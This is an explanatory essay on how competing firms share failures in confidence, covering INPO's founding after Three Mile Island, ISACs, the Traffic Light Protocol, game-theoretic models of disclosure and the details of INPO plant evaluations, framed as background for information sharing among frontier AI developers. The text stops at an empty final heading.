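# How competitors share failures in confidence: INPO, ISACs and the Traffic Light Protocol

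## Failures that rivals tell only one another

In closed-circle sharing, competitors give one another sensitive information about their failures on condition that it stays among the members. US nuclear operators have done this since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded and pay for. Banks, electricity companies and many others share information about cyberattacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Senders can use the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to tell recipients how far they may pass a report on. The newest circle is made up of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

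### A stuck valve in Ohio

The nuclear industry set up its group for sharing failures in confidence after a lesson from one plant failed to reach another. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators there made the same mistake as those at Davis-Besse.

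The mistake was natural. Both plants had pressurized-water reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, in which pumps drive water past the fuel at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above a body of water, and the relief valve at the top of the tank opens when the pressure climbs too high. Operators had no gauge for how much water covered the fuel, so they judged it from the water level in the pressurizer, which works as long as nothing leaks. But if the valve sticks open, steam escapes, the pressure drops, and water elsewhere in the system starts to boil. The swelling mixture pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge reading rises while the reactor is losing coolant.

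At Davis-Besse the operators saw the water level rise and cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water. Their mistake did no serious harm because the reactor was running at 9 per cent of its power and someone stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve. These details come from the report of the Kemeny Commission, which President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island and which was led by John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College.

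On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was running close to full power. A light on the control panel showed that the signal holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It stayed open for more than two hours. They too saw the water level rise and cut back the pumps. Part of the core melted, though the commission could not yet tell how much when it reported that October. *Three Mile Island*, a page from ENEC, the United Arab Emirates' nuclear energy company, ranks the accident as the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear plants, with a small release of radioactivity and no detectable health effects. The commission thought the accident would have remained a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on through the early stages.

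Davis-Besse in 1977 was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classes near misses as incidents, along with events that did cause harm, and separates both from flaws in a system, which may exist for years before anything happens. Under that scheme, a valve's tendency to stick is a flaw, while the valve sticking at 9 per cent power with a crew that misreads the gauge is a near miss. The near miss is much more informative because it shows what people do when the valve sticks.

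Several people had extracted that information. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, had both investigated the Davis-Besse event. The Kemeny Commission found an internal memorandum, written more than a year before the accident, in which a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, itself a nuclear operator, had independently worked out how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and his analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. But neither sent the utilities anything before the accident that drew attention to what operators should do.

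The regulator had a file on the Davis-Besse event, which nobody had hidden. But no one in the industry had the job of reading such files, picking out the one that mattered and sending an instruction to every crew with a similar reactor. On its own, the case supports collecting and delivering reports but not keeping them confidential, since a public bulletin would have served the crew at Three Mile Island just as well.

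A small part of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations concerned what the industry should do for itself. The commission held that meeting government regulations does not by itself make a plant safe, so the industry must set and police its own standards of excellence, with independent evaluations. It also called for a systematic review of operating experience at all nuclear plants and an international network to get the results quickly to everyone they affected. Operating experience is the industry's term for reports of events, defects and near misses at plants, and the lessons drawn from them.

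### Publish, stay silent, or tell a few

A different sort of failure shows why competitors might share in confidence. Suppose a bank discovers that intruders entered its network through the remote-access product its staff use to work from home. A password-reset request with one field left blank lets the sender in without the code that should arrive by phone. The manufacturer has no fix yet, and many of the bank's competitors use the same product. The bank's engineers write two pages explaining how the trick works, which setting to switch off, and which internet addresses the intruders connected from. Each address is an indicator, a technical trace of an attack that others can search for in their own systems. A competitor's engineer could use the two pages to protect their own network within hours, but a thief who had never heard of the trick could use them just as quickly to break in.

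If the bank publishes, it reaches everyone who uses the product, including the small hospital that nobody would have thought to invite into a group of banks, and outside researchers can check the diagnosis. But it also shows thieves how to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. The intruders learn which of their addresses the bank has spotted and move to others, so the indicators lose much of their value within days. The bank has also admitted its weakness to customers and their lawyers.

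Silence avoids all of that, but it mostly harms others, since the next bank finds out about the attack by losing money. The silent bank suffers too, because another victim may have information it lacks (who the intruders were, what they did once inside) and has no reason to share it with a company that never shares anything in return.

Telling a limited group gets the two pages to engineers who can use them and, with luck, keeps them away from thieves. But the warning doesn't reach the hospital, which remains exposed, and the public can't see whether the bank ever repaired anything. Each extra member is one more company that the warning can protect and one more place from which it can leak, and no rule removes that tension. Once the manufacturer has shipped a fix and customers have installed it, publishing is much less risky, so a report can reasonably start in a closed circle and be made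 public later.

A company can also report a failure to a regulator, and the law often requires it to. But the regulator may want to punish as well as learn. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, note that systems built to do both are rare, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose frank accounts would teach the most. The closed circles described here are built for learning and leave public accountability to others.

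The stuck valve is only partly like the bank's dilemma, because describing the failure would have done little to help an attacker. When nuclear operators insist on privacy, it seems to protect frank criticism of a plant and its managers more than information an attacker could use.

### INPO

The utilities founded INPO, and they began work on it before the Kemeny Commission had reported. One founder later told the NRC that in April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident, many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other concentrate on safety. A committee under the Atomic Industrial Forum, an association of organisations with an interest in nuclear power, recommended an institute, according to an account published by the National Academies. On 28 June four industry groups announced plans for it, as Mattson (1979) told the NRC's commissioners in *August 17, 1979 Meeting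 with Industry Representatives*. The commission's report came out at the end of October and already mentioned the new institute as a possible home for the programme of standards and evaluations it wanted. Its recommendations can therefore have prompted, at most, the formal founding in December 1979, which *our history*, a page from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), presents as a response to them. More likely, the utilities expected that such a programme would be set up and preferred to design it themselves.

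Every organisation with the authority to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO from the beginning, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), which listed 27 members at the time. Foreign operators and equipment suppliers take part through separate programmes. Dues, based on each member's number of sites and reactors, supplied most of that year's $81.6 million budget. The staff has hardly changed in size since then. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, gives 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry. The board consists of chief executives of the utilities whose plants INPO judges. Place, an INPO executive vice president, told Gallier that they expect INPO to be demanding.

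Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO, although TerraPower, which develops new reactor designs, has joined (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Place attributes the startups' reluctance to concerns about intellectual property. They have designs to protect, and INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them just so that conversations can begin. A startup that reports a problem with the reactor it hopes to sell reveals more than an established utility that reports a failed pump.

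INPO circulates operating experience, performance data and reports of equipment failures among all its members. It also evaluates plants through confidential on-site reviews, in which its own staff and experts lent by other operators measure a plant against standards that INPO and the industry wrote together and that often exceed the NRC's requirements. The detailed results go to the company that runs the plant and not to the other members, so a rival learns that a valve stuck and what to do about it, but can't read INPO's detailed findings on the plant where it happened. Members insured through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have authorised it to read their reports at INPO's office, and plants are encouraged to let the NRC review their results on site. INPO also keeps personnel matters and certain cost and power-marketing data private, and members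 promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. That promise became more important when deregulation put some utilities in competition with one another, but by INPO's account the industry reaffirmed the sharing.

### The ISACs

The ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton issued in May 1998 to protect the country's critical infrastructure from attack, including attack through computer networks. Private companies owned most of that infrastructure, and the directive encouraged them to create a centre that would gather reports from companies, analyse them, remove what was too sensitive and pass on the rest. The directive described a single centre, but industry set up separate centres for different sectors, starting with the banks, which opened the Financial Services ISAC in 1999. Electricity, health care, aviation, car manufacturing and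 other sectors have since set up their own.

An ISAC's members belong to one sector, so they usually compete for the same customers and face the same attackers. They report threat indicators, intruders' methods, weaknesses they have found and defences that worked. Analysts at the centre compare the reports, add information from government and other sources, and send warnings to members. Membership and contributions are generally voluntary, so a bank can belong for years and read everything without sending anything.

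A nuclear operator's report to INPO is about its own equipment and people, whereas a report to an ISAC usually involves an outside attacker who is trying to do the same thing to other companies. That probably makes the ISAC report less embarrassing to send, but it also makes a leak more dangerous, because the attacker may read it.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

TLP is a labelling convention, with no members and no staff to receive reports. A British government agency devised it in the early 2000s. Its labels run from red, for the named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. Whoever first shares a report chooses the label. In the bank's case, the engineers might label the page that explains the trick more strictly than the list of addresses. A recipient could then give the addresses to the contractor who runs its firewall and keep the rest to itself. ISACs use these labels on what they circulate.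 INPO has its own markings, and its 2007 report carries the words "General Distribution" inside the cover.

### What each of them can do about silence

The differences are clearest when a company has a failure and tells nobody. INPO may find out anyway, because its teams visit the plant, watch the crews work and examine the data. An ISAC has no inspectors and relies on what members choose to send. TLP does not apply, since there is no report to label.

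The three differ in much the same way when a recipient ignores a warning. INPO's members expect it to check that a plant has fixed the problems INPO found. An ISAC can send the warning again. A Traffic Light Protocol label governs only whom the recipient may tell. "An INPO for AI" would therefore ask much more of frontier AI developers than an AI ISAC would. Developers who joined an INPO would be letting people from rival companies in to look at how they work, whereas an ISAC would ask them only to send reports when they saw fit.

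## Why a company would tell its rivals about a failure

The bank whose engineers wrote two pages on how intruders got in has several reasons not to share them. Writing the report and clearing it with lawyers takes hours. If it leaks, customers and business partners may lose confidence in the bank, investors may sell its shares, and people whose data the intruders took may sue. Sharing the report also helps competitors. If only this bank knows how to block the attack, the intruders may move on to another bank, whose customers may then switch to this one. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) lists all of these reasons except the lawsuits. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds that companies feared liability even for information they had shared in good faith.

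Reports shared in confidence sometimes leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company that cut its ties in January 2003 with CERT, a US government-funded centre that collects reports of software flaws. The company complained that CERT had passed its reports to outsiders, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

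Studies that Naghizadeh and Liu cite found that companies lost market value after publicly announcing a breach. A report shared within a closed group does that sort of damage only if it leaks, so the expected harm from sharing it depends heavily on how well the members keep secrets.

If the bank shares its report, other banks may send reports in return, which spares it some attacks and the expense of working out every defence alone. If its report prevents a disaster at another bank, the bank also avoids its share of any damage that would have spread across the industry. But the other banks' reports don't depend on this particular one. If they are going to share anyway, the bank can read what they send and stay silent, which economists call free-riding.

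### Two models

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, 2003) showed that free-riding can stop firms from sharing information even when sharing has no direct cost. They modelled two firms, each deciding how much to spend on protecting its data. A firm's own spending makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns, and so does the information it receives from the other firm. Receiving more information reduces what a firm gains from its own spending or leaves it unchanged. Gordon and colleagues deliberately assumed that a breach at one firm neither helps nor harms the other, which leaves out the most obvious motive for silence.

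Invented numbers can illustrate the simplest case. Suppose two firms would each spend 100 if they worked alone, and each shares half of what it learns from its spending. Each can then stay as safe as before by spending only about 67, because half of the other firm's 67 makes up the rest.

Suppose one firm stops sharing but still receives what its partner shares. The partner now receives nothing and goes back to spending 100. The silent firm still benefits from half of that spending, so it can cut its own to 50. It spends 17 less than when both shared, and its partner spends 33 more. If both firms stop sharing, each spends 100 again.

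Gordon and colleagues proved more general versions of this. If someone could enforce sharing at no cost, the sum of each firm's security spending and expected losses would always fall. Security might not improve, since firms that receive help also spend less. In one numerical example, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. Each firm also spends less than would be best for the two together, because it ignores the benefit to its partner. If the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing.

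Gordon and colleagues are not quite right to call mutual silence the only equilibrium (the only pair of choices from which neither firm would want to move alone). In the example, a firm whose partner has gone silent spends 100 whether it tells or not, so it might as well tell. But because the firm is indifferent, even a small added expense, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, would make silence the better choice.

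As a remedy, they analysed a scheme in which the sharing organisation would bill each member for the other members' actual losses and pay back a fixed sum, so that honest members would break even on average. Each firm would then have a financial reason to help prevent breaches at its rivals. The scheme assumes that the organisation can measure losses and knows how each member's security works, which is hard to achieve when companies are reluctant to report a breach at all.

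Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model of two firms that sell competing products. Each firm chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then both set prices. A firm that shares incurs "leakage costs", the business it loses when customers learn of its breaches. But sharing also raises demand for the competitor's product, because customers have more confidence in a firm whose competitor shares information with it.

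In the model, a firm benefits from telling a rival about a failure because this increases demand for the rival's product. The rival then charges more, which lets the firm raise its own price too. Each firm shares until the risk of leaks outweighs this gain, so firms share some information without any enforcement, but never all of it. When one firm shares more, so does the other. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because they then have a price war to avoid, and large firms share more because they sell more units. If the products didn't compete at all, firms would not get this gain and would not share.

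These results depend on customers rewarding the sharing. If sharing made customers less confident, the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model would share nothing. The incentive also weakens if a report lowers a competitor's cost on every unit it sells, because the competitor can then cut its prices. That moves the outcome back towards the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues described. Customers can find out that a company belongs to an ISAC, but they can hardly tell whether it shares anything, so the reward for sharing may go to members who only receive reports.

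Gal-Or and Ghose found that even when firms have an incentive to share, those acting alone share less than would maximise the industry's joint profits, and that the level that maximises those profits is still below what is best for society. They therefore wanted the government to encourage firms to coordinate their sharing but forbid them to coordinate prices. The ban matters because firms' motive for sharing is to soften price competition.

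Neither model was tested against data. Gordon and colleagues thought the little evidence available in 2003 pointed to minimal sharing among ISAC members, and both papers called for empirical studies.

### A worked example

The two models differ on how a rival's misfortune affects a firm. A smaller example, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on this effect.

In a simple model, two firms each have a flaw every round, and each decides whether to tell the other about it. A report from the rival cuts a firm's risk of an accident by 6 percentage points. An accident costs the firm that has it 100 and the other firm 20. Reporting a flaw costs the reporting firm 3.

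Suppose firm A tells and firm B does not. B's risk falls by 6 points, which is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to B. A gains only because it is less likely to suffer from B's accident:

0.06 × 20 − 3 = 1.2 − 3 = −1.8

If both tell, A also receives B's report, and each firm gains:

0.06 × 100 + 0.06 × 20 − 3 = 6 + 1.2 − 3 = 4.2

The table gives A's gain in each case, compared with a world in which both hide.

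| | B tells | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| A tells | 4.2 | −1.8 |
| A hides | 6 | 0 |

A is 1.8 better off hiding, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hide and get nothing, though each would have got 4.2 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Naghizadeh and Liu based their model of security sharing on a version for any number of firms.

The dilemma disappears when a rival's accident costs a firm more than 50. If it costs 60 instead of 20, for example, telling is worth 0.06 × 60 = 3.6 to the firm, which is more than the 3 it costs, so each firm tells even if the other stays silent.

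If telling costs 8, though, even mutual telling loses money, because the two benefits total only 7.2. The risk of a leak could raise the cost from 3 to 8. Suppose the paperwork costs 1 and a leak would cost 100. Telling then costs 3 if the chance of a leak is 2 per cent, and 8 if it is 7 per cent. A few careless members could therefore make silence the better choice for everyone by making leaks more likely. The reports also have to be useful. Even if telling costs only 3, mutual telling loses money when a report cuts the rival's risk by less than 2.5 percentage points.

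### Playing again

Companies in an industry deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that hides a failure now may stop receiving its rival's reports later. Suppose both firms report their failures until one discovers that the other has hidden something, and then neither reports again. Let δ be the value a firm puts on a payoff next round, as a fraction of the same payoff this round. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

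A firm that always tells, with a rival that does the same, gets

4.2 + 4.2δ + 4.2δ² + … = 4.2 / (1 − δ)

If the rival always discovers hiding, a firm that hides gets 6 once and nothing afterwards. Telling is at least as good when

4.2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6
4.2 ≥ 6 − 6δ
δ ≥ 0.3

Almost any company that expects to exist next year values the future that much.

But suppose the rival discovers hiding only one time in ten. A firm that hides now gets 6, and with a probability of 0.9 it can do the same again next round. Call the total value of hiding H. Then

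H = 6 + 0.9δH, so H = 6 / (1 − 0.9δ)

Telling is at least as good when

4.2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6 / (1 − 0.9δ)
4.2 − 3.78δ ≥ 6 − 6δ
2.22δ ≥ 1.8
δ ≥ 0.81 (approximately)

A real company could easily fall below that threshold. If a round lasts a year, a company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year and expects a one-in-eight chance of leaving the business each year has a δ of about 0.80. The threshold rises to about 0.98 if the rival discovers hiding only one time in a hundred, and if the rival never discovers it, no amount of patience is enough.

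False accusations make sharing harder to sustain. Suppose that sharing breaks down in 10 per cent of the rounds in which a firm hides a failure and, by mistake, in 2 per cent of the rounds in which both firms report theirs. The threshold then rises from 0.81 to about 0.86, because honesty no longer guarantees that a firm will keep receiving reports.

In Naghizadeh and Liu's model, an outside monitor judges whether each firm has disclosed everything and publishes its verdicts, which can be wrong in either direction. They proved that firms can sustain nearly full disclosure if they are patient enough. They assumed that the monitor catches concealment more than half the time, but their proof needs only that honest and dishonest firms are accused at different rates. Firms can also sustain disclosure without a monitor if they can tell one another whom they suspect, though public verdicts make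 this easier because everyone acts on the same information.

Patience makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to hide its failures, both will hide them, however much they value the future. The threat to stop sharing must also be believable. Two firms can easily stop sharing with each other, but a member of a group of several hundred knows that the group is unlikely to shut down because one member withheld something.

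These thresholds are the best argument for inspection. Where submission is voluntary, as in an ISAC, a member can say that nothing went wrong, or send a trivial report instead of a serious one, and the centre can't tell that the member is being dishonest. INPO's visiting teams have some chance of finding what a member left out. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two lowers the threshold from 0.81 to 0.46. An ISAC can't get the same effect by making its members care more about the future, because it can only ask them to.

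### Hostages of each other

Gal-Or and Ghose's motive for sharing can hardly explain INPO, because its founders mostly did not compete for customers until deregulation. They did share a reputation. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's study of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, draws on well over a hundred interviews and attributes the industry's change of conduct to this common fate. Nuclear operators are hostages of each other because the public will hold an accident at one plant against all of them. David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, said in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that the operators realised the whole industry was no more viable than its worst performer, so each had an interest in policing the rest.

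In the worked example, being a hostage makes the 20 much larger. If it rises above 50, a company tells its rivals about a failure without needing anything in return. Public anger after an accident has roughly the effect Gordon and colleagues wanted from their charge, because it makes each company suffer for the others' failures.

The thesis also explains why utilities would lend their own experts to examine another utility's plant, which the exchange of reports does not explain. If a rival's accident would cost a firm 60, an inspection that cut the risk of that accident by 10 percentage points would be worth 6 to the firm, even if the firm learned nothing from it.

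A shared fate gives every operator a reason to want an institution like INPO, but each would still prefer to free-ride and let the others pay for the inspectors. Someone therefore has to get every member to pay its dues and let the inspectors in.

Industry figures have warned that one company's accident could hurt them all. At a WANO meeting in 2003, an executive of the French utility EDF said that even a minor accident could turn opinion against nuclear energy in France and perhaps the world. Global Chance, a French association that studies energy policy, quotes him but notes that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl stopped nuclear programmes in many countries while barely affecting the French industry. An accident evidently does not harm every country's nuclear industry equally.

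Sometimes one company's failure affects others through a regulator. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, NRC staff recommended filters for the gases that operators might have to vent from a damaged reactor, according to Physics Today's *the past and future of nuclear regulation*. They estimated that the filters would cost US utilities, which had no part in the accident, $15 million to $20 million per reactor.

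The thesis holds only if outsiders blame the whole industry, and they may not. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, investigators found failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean and questioned the safety culture of the entire industry. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the American Petroleum Institute, which represents the oil companies, replied that a single incident should not cast doubt on all of them. The institute was defending its members, so its reply is weak evidence of what the public thought. But companies have less reason to police one another if they expect to keep the blame on the one that failed.

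A firm may even profit from a rival's accident. Suppose the accident brings it 20 in new business instead of costing it 20. Each firm is still 1.8 better off if both tell, but the gain from hiding grows from 1.8 to 4.2. The patience required rises to 0.7 if the rival always discovers the hiding, and to 0.96 if the rival discovers it one time in ten.

The commission that investigated the spill suggested that the oil industry might police itself along INPO's lines, but oil differs from nuclear power in other ways. Scientific American's *Safety First* pointed out that offshore rigs work in more varied conditions, with more varied technology, than the 104 reactors the United States then had. A lesson from one rig is therefore less likely to help another. The oil companies might also have needed an exemption from antitrust law.

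Victor added that in almost every successful case of self-regulation he knew of, a government was ready to impose something worse. His example was the electricity companies, which organised themselves to make the grid more reliable after a huge blackout in the north-eastern United States because they expected inflexible rules if they did not. On this view, it may not matter much whether the public blames every company, as long as the regulator is prepared to blame them all.

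*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes the same collective action problem among AI developers, who risk their reputations by sharing incidents and cannot count on competitors to do the same. Whether one developer's failure would also harm the others is a separate question.

Confidentiality may help to keep nuclear operators vulnerable to one another's accidents. Outsiders who can't read INPO's detailed findings have more trouble telling a well-run plant from a badly run one, so they have more reason to distrust them all. If INPO published the findings, the best operators could show that they were better run than the worst, and they would have less to lose from an accident at somebody else's plant.

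## How an INPO plant evaluation works

US nuclear operators check on one another through INPO, which sends a team to every plant. The team watches people work, tells the company's chief executive in private what it found, and returns later to see whether the plant has fixed the problems.

Most of the published detail about this procedure comes from INPO itself. INPO described its methods in 2007 and again in January 2025, in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the United States submitted for other countries to review. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an independent report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. Both the schedule and the evaluation team have changed since then.

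| | INPO's account of 2007 | INPO's account of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between visits | About two years | About two years |
| Type of visit | A full evaluation each time | A full review, then a shorter visit, in turn |
| Size of a full team | About 15 to 20 people | About 18 to 25 people |
| Part played by WANO | A WANO review replaced INPO's own about every six years | Every full review is a WANO review |

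INPO introduced the shorter visit in 2021. The basic team has only four members: the INPO official who follows that plant all year, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the closing meeting, and a "host peer" from the industry. INPO adds people if the plant's record suggests trouble. A plant it considers well run can therefore go about four years without a visit from a full team.

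### Before the team arrives

Plants send INPO operating data every month. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Gallier that the data range from the performance of single components to the number of events at the plant. He said that every station INPO deals with has reported the same items since about 2023, so the data can be compared. An INPO official called a continuum leader watches the figures for about six stations and talks regularly to the people who run them. INPO uses what this official learns to help decide how many people to send on the next visit and what they look at.

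Some evaluators go to the plant early, often during an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling and repairs. INPO chooses such periods because the staff have more work than usual and may cut corners when jobs run late, even if they work well on quiet days.

The team judges what it sees against written performance objectives and criteria. Each objective describes broadly how a well-run plant performs, and the criteria under it are more specific. The current set covers 15 areas. Some are departments, such as operations, maintenance and chemistry, while others cut across departments, such as equipment reliability or how managers lead. The objectives apply regardless of a company's circumstances. If a labour agreement gets in the way of an objective, the company has to resolve the conflict.

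GAO noted that INPO expects plants to meet its objectives but doesn't prescribe how. In a hypothetical case, a regulation might require a pump to deliver a certain flow when tested, while an INPO objective might be that the plant finds out why its pumps keep breaking down. A plant can pass every flow test and still fall short of the objective, but two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the plant has met it.

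### Watching people work

Every evaluation tests the plant's crews on abnormal and emergency conditions in a simulator, a working copy of the control room. INPO could, for instance, recreate the accident at Three Mile Island, where the gauge showed the water level rising while the reactor leaked, and see whether anyone questions the gauge. Without the simulator, INPO could not learn this about a crew until something went wrong at the plant.

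Evaluators also observe people at work in the plant, including during refuelling, reactor startups and shutdowns, and fire and emergency drills if the timing allows. INPO wants them to look at behaviour as well as results. In maintenance, for example, they might stand beside a mechanic to see whether he follows the written procedure or works from memory. The repair may turn out fine either way, so they could not tell the difference from the plant's records.

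The team also checks what the plant has done about warnings from elsewhere in the industry. INPO reported in 2007 that evaluators following up one such warning had recently found a problem in a transformer that would probably have destroyed it. The plant already had the warning, but the problem was found only when the evaluators checked what the plant had done about it.

Throughout the visit, the evaluators assess the plant's safety culture, which the industry defines as the values and behaviour that put nuclear safety ahead of everything else. They then sort their observations into strengths and "areas for improvement". Each area for improvement describes a gap between the plant's performance and the standard, and what the team thinks caused it.

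### The meeting with the chief executive

The visit ends with a meeting where INPO gives the results to the chief executive of the company that owns the plant. The chief executive usually works far from the control room but decides the plant's budget and who manages it.

At the meeting the team also passes on comments that INPO describes as subjective and often intuitive. For example, evaluators may suspect, but be unable to prove, that supervisors have stopped bringing bad news to the plant manager. They could hardly publish that, but a chief executive can act on it before the problem shows up in the figures. INPO officials told GAO that if evaluations became public, plants would be less candid and would aim to satisfy the rules instead of trying to excel. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but publication probably would end private comments like these.

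According to INPO's 2025 account in the NRC report, teams now also assess whether a plant is likely to keep up its performance. INPO's department managers add a forecast for the next six months in each of 13 areas.

The company has to respond in writing. In the procedure INPO described in 2007, the final report included the company's response to each area for improvement and the repairs or changes it promised. Later teams check whether these worked. INPO also counts how many areas for improvement resemble ones from the plant's previous evaluation, which is a sensible test of whether plants fix their problems. It reported steady improvement on this measure since 2005 but gave no numbers.

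### A rating from 1 to 5

The chief executive also learns the plant's overall rating. The practice goes back to 1983, when INPO prepared indicators on each plant for its annual meeting of chief executives. One indicator was an overall assessment based on evaluations and the judgement of INPO's team managers and senior staff. With its board's approval, INPO began giving every chief executive such an assessment privately after each evaluation, and eventually expressed it as a number.

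A rating of 1 means excellent, and a 5 means the margin of safety is substantially reduced. By 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade. INPO described plants rated 1 or 2 as self-critical, with strong leaders and very reliable equipment. At plants rated 3 or 4, it might find leaders who set low standards, widespread equipment problems, and staff with gaps in basic knowledge.

Ratings from different years are hard to compare. INPO reported in 2007 that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed about the same while its standards rose, so a plant could improve for years and keep the same rating. In 2025 it reported that the number in the lower categories had fallen substantially. The plants could be better, or INPO's standards could be rising more slowly. The public can't tell which because INPO does not publish the ratings.

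A poor result can also make insurance more expensive, because the industry's insurer reads the evaluation reports. The NRC's inspectors at the plant may read them too.

### Reviewers on loan

INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, more than twice its permanent staff. If its 22 members supplied all of them, each would lend about 30 on average, but some come from abroad. Other employees of nuclear companies join INPO for 18 to 24 months and make up about a third of its technical staff. In 2007, a full evaluation team included licensed senior operators and other specialists from rival companies, some people from the host company, and an industry executive as adviser.

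INPO's main argument for using staff lent by other plants is that their experience is current. A maintenance manager from another plant knows which checks a tired crew is tempted to skip, and how a manager can make a repair backlog look shorter by reclassifying some of the work. Someone who left plant work fifteen years ago may have forgotten these things, or may know only how people did them then.

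Reviewers lent by other companies also learn from the plant they evaluate. If it has a better way to plan an outage, a reviewer can see the method work, rather than only read about it in a report, and copy it at her own plant the following month. INPO regards this as one of the main benefits of the system, though it has not published any measure of how much the reviewers' own plants improve. The benefit gives companies a reason, beyond fear of an accident elsewhere, to lend capable people to a competitor.

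A reviewer on loan from another plant may be lenient because staff from the plant she is reviewing may one day review hers. INPO's accounts don't discuss this drawback, but INPO's own managers lead the teams and take part in the rating, which should limit its effect.

NRC staff have given GAO differing opinions of the evaluations. Around 1981, members of an NRC inspection team went along on some of INPO's first visits. They later told GAO that INPO's evaluations resembled their own inspections of plant management but were more comprehensive, and the NRC cut back its own inspections as a result. By 1991, NRC staff were telling GAO that INPO's findings were "very general" and that the inspectors stationed at each plant already knew about any serious safety problem in them.

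Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, was more complimentary in *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), an NRC conference discussion. King had once observed an evaluation at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina. He said that INPO had at times noticed a trend in a plant's performance before the NRC did, while the plant was still meeting every legal requirement. He gave no example, and INPO's chief executive was on stage with him. Still, the opinions are compatible, because a finding that supervisors have grown complacent is too general for an inspector who needs to show that a plant broke a rule, but a utility's chief executive may need to hear it.

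### A separate board for training

INPO also reviews how plants train their operators, mechanics, engineers and other technical staff. A company first evaluates its own training programmes. A team from INPO and the industry then visits, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit each programme or renew its accreditation. The board can also postpone a decision, put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. In 2007, companies had to renew accreditation every four years; they now do so every six.

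In a plant evaluation, INPO gathers the evidence and judges it, but for training it only gathers the evidence. Place told Gallier that five people, drawn from a pool of 16 to 24, hear each training case, and that three of the five do not work for a nuclear utility. The pool includes academics, people who run training in other industries, and NRC nominees.

The board sometimes refuses to renew a programme's accreditation. In 2006 it renewed 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants then spent heavily on improvements and kept their accreditation.

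The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its training rule, and Place called this the only part of INPO's work tied directly to regulation. That is probably why outsiders have a majority in accreditation decisions but not in plant evaluations. When a private body's decision stands in for a regulator's, the public has a stronger claim to know that the industry isn't simply approving itself.

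### WANO and its reviews

Nuclear operators around the world founded WANO after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, ten years after INPO's founding by Place's account. The reasoning was the same as in the United States, but applied across borders. Place told Gallier that INPO helps foreign plants largely because poor performance anywhere could affect the stations it is responsible for.

WANO works through four regional centres and is setting up another in Shanghai. INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include all the US nuclear utilities and operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. INPO also supplies WANO with its standards and event reports, though US export controls have forced it to share less in recent years.

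A WANO peer review uses much the same method as an INPO evaluation, with reviewers from other countries on the team. The two organisations now publish their objectives and criteria jointly so that teams everywhere apply the same standard. WANO has organised its services around a four-year review cycle. Between reviews, its specialists study each plant's data, meet to agree on where the plant falls short and how much help it needs, and discuss the results with the plant's managers.

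INPO used to carry out most reviews of American plants, with an occasional WANO review. Now all full reviews are WANO reviews, and the distinction has largely disappeared. INPO runs the centre that carries them out, and INPO's chief executive is also the centre's vice chairman. The foreign reviewers bring an outside perspective, but a US plant does not get a second opinion from an independent organisation.

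### What a visit can miss

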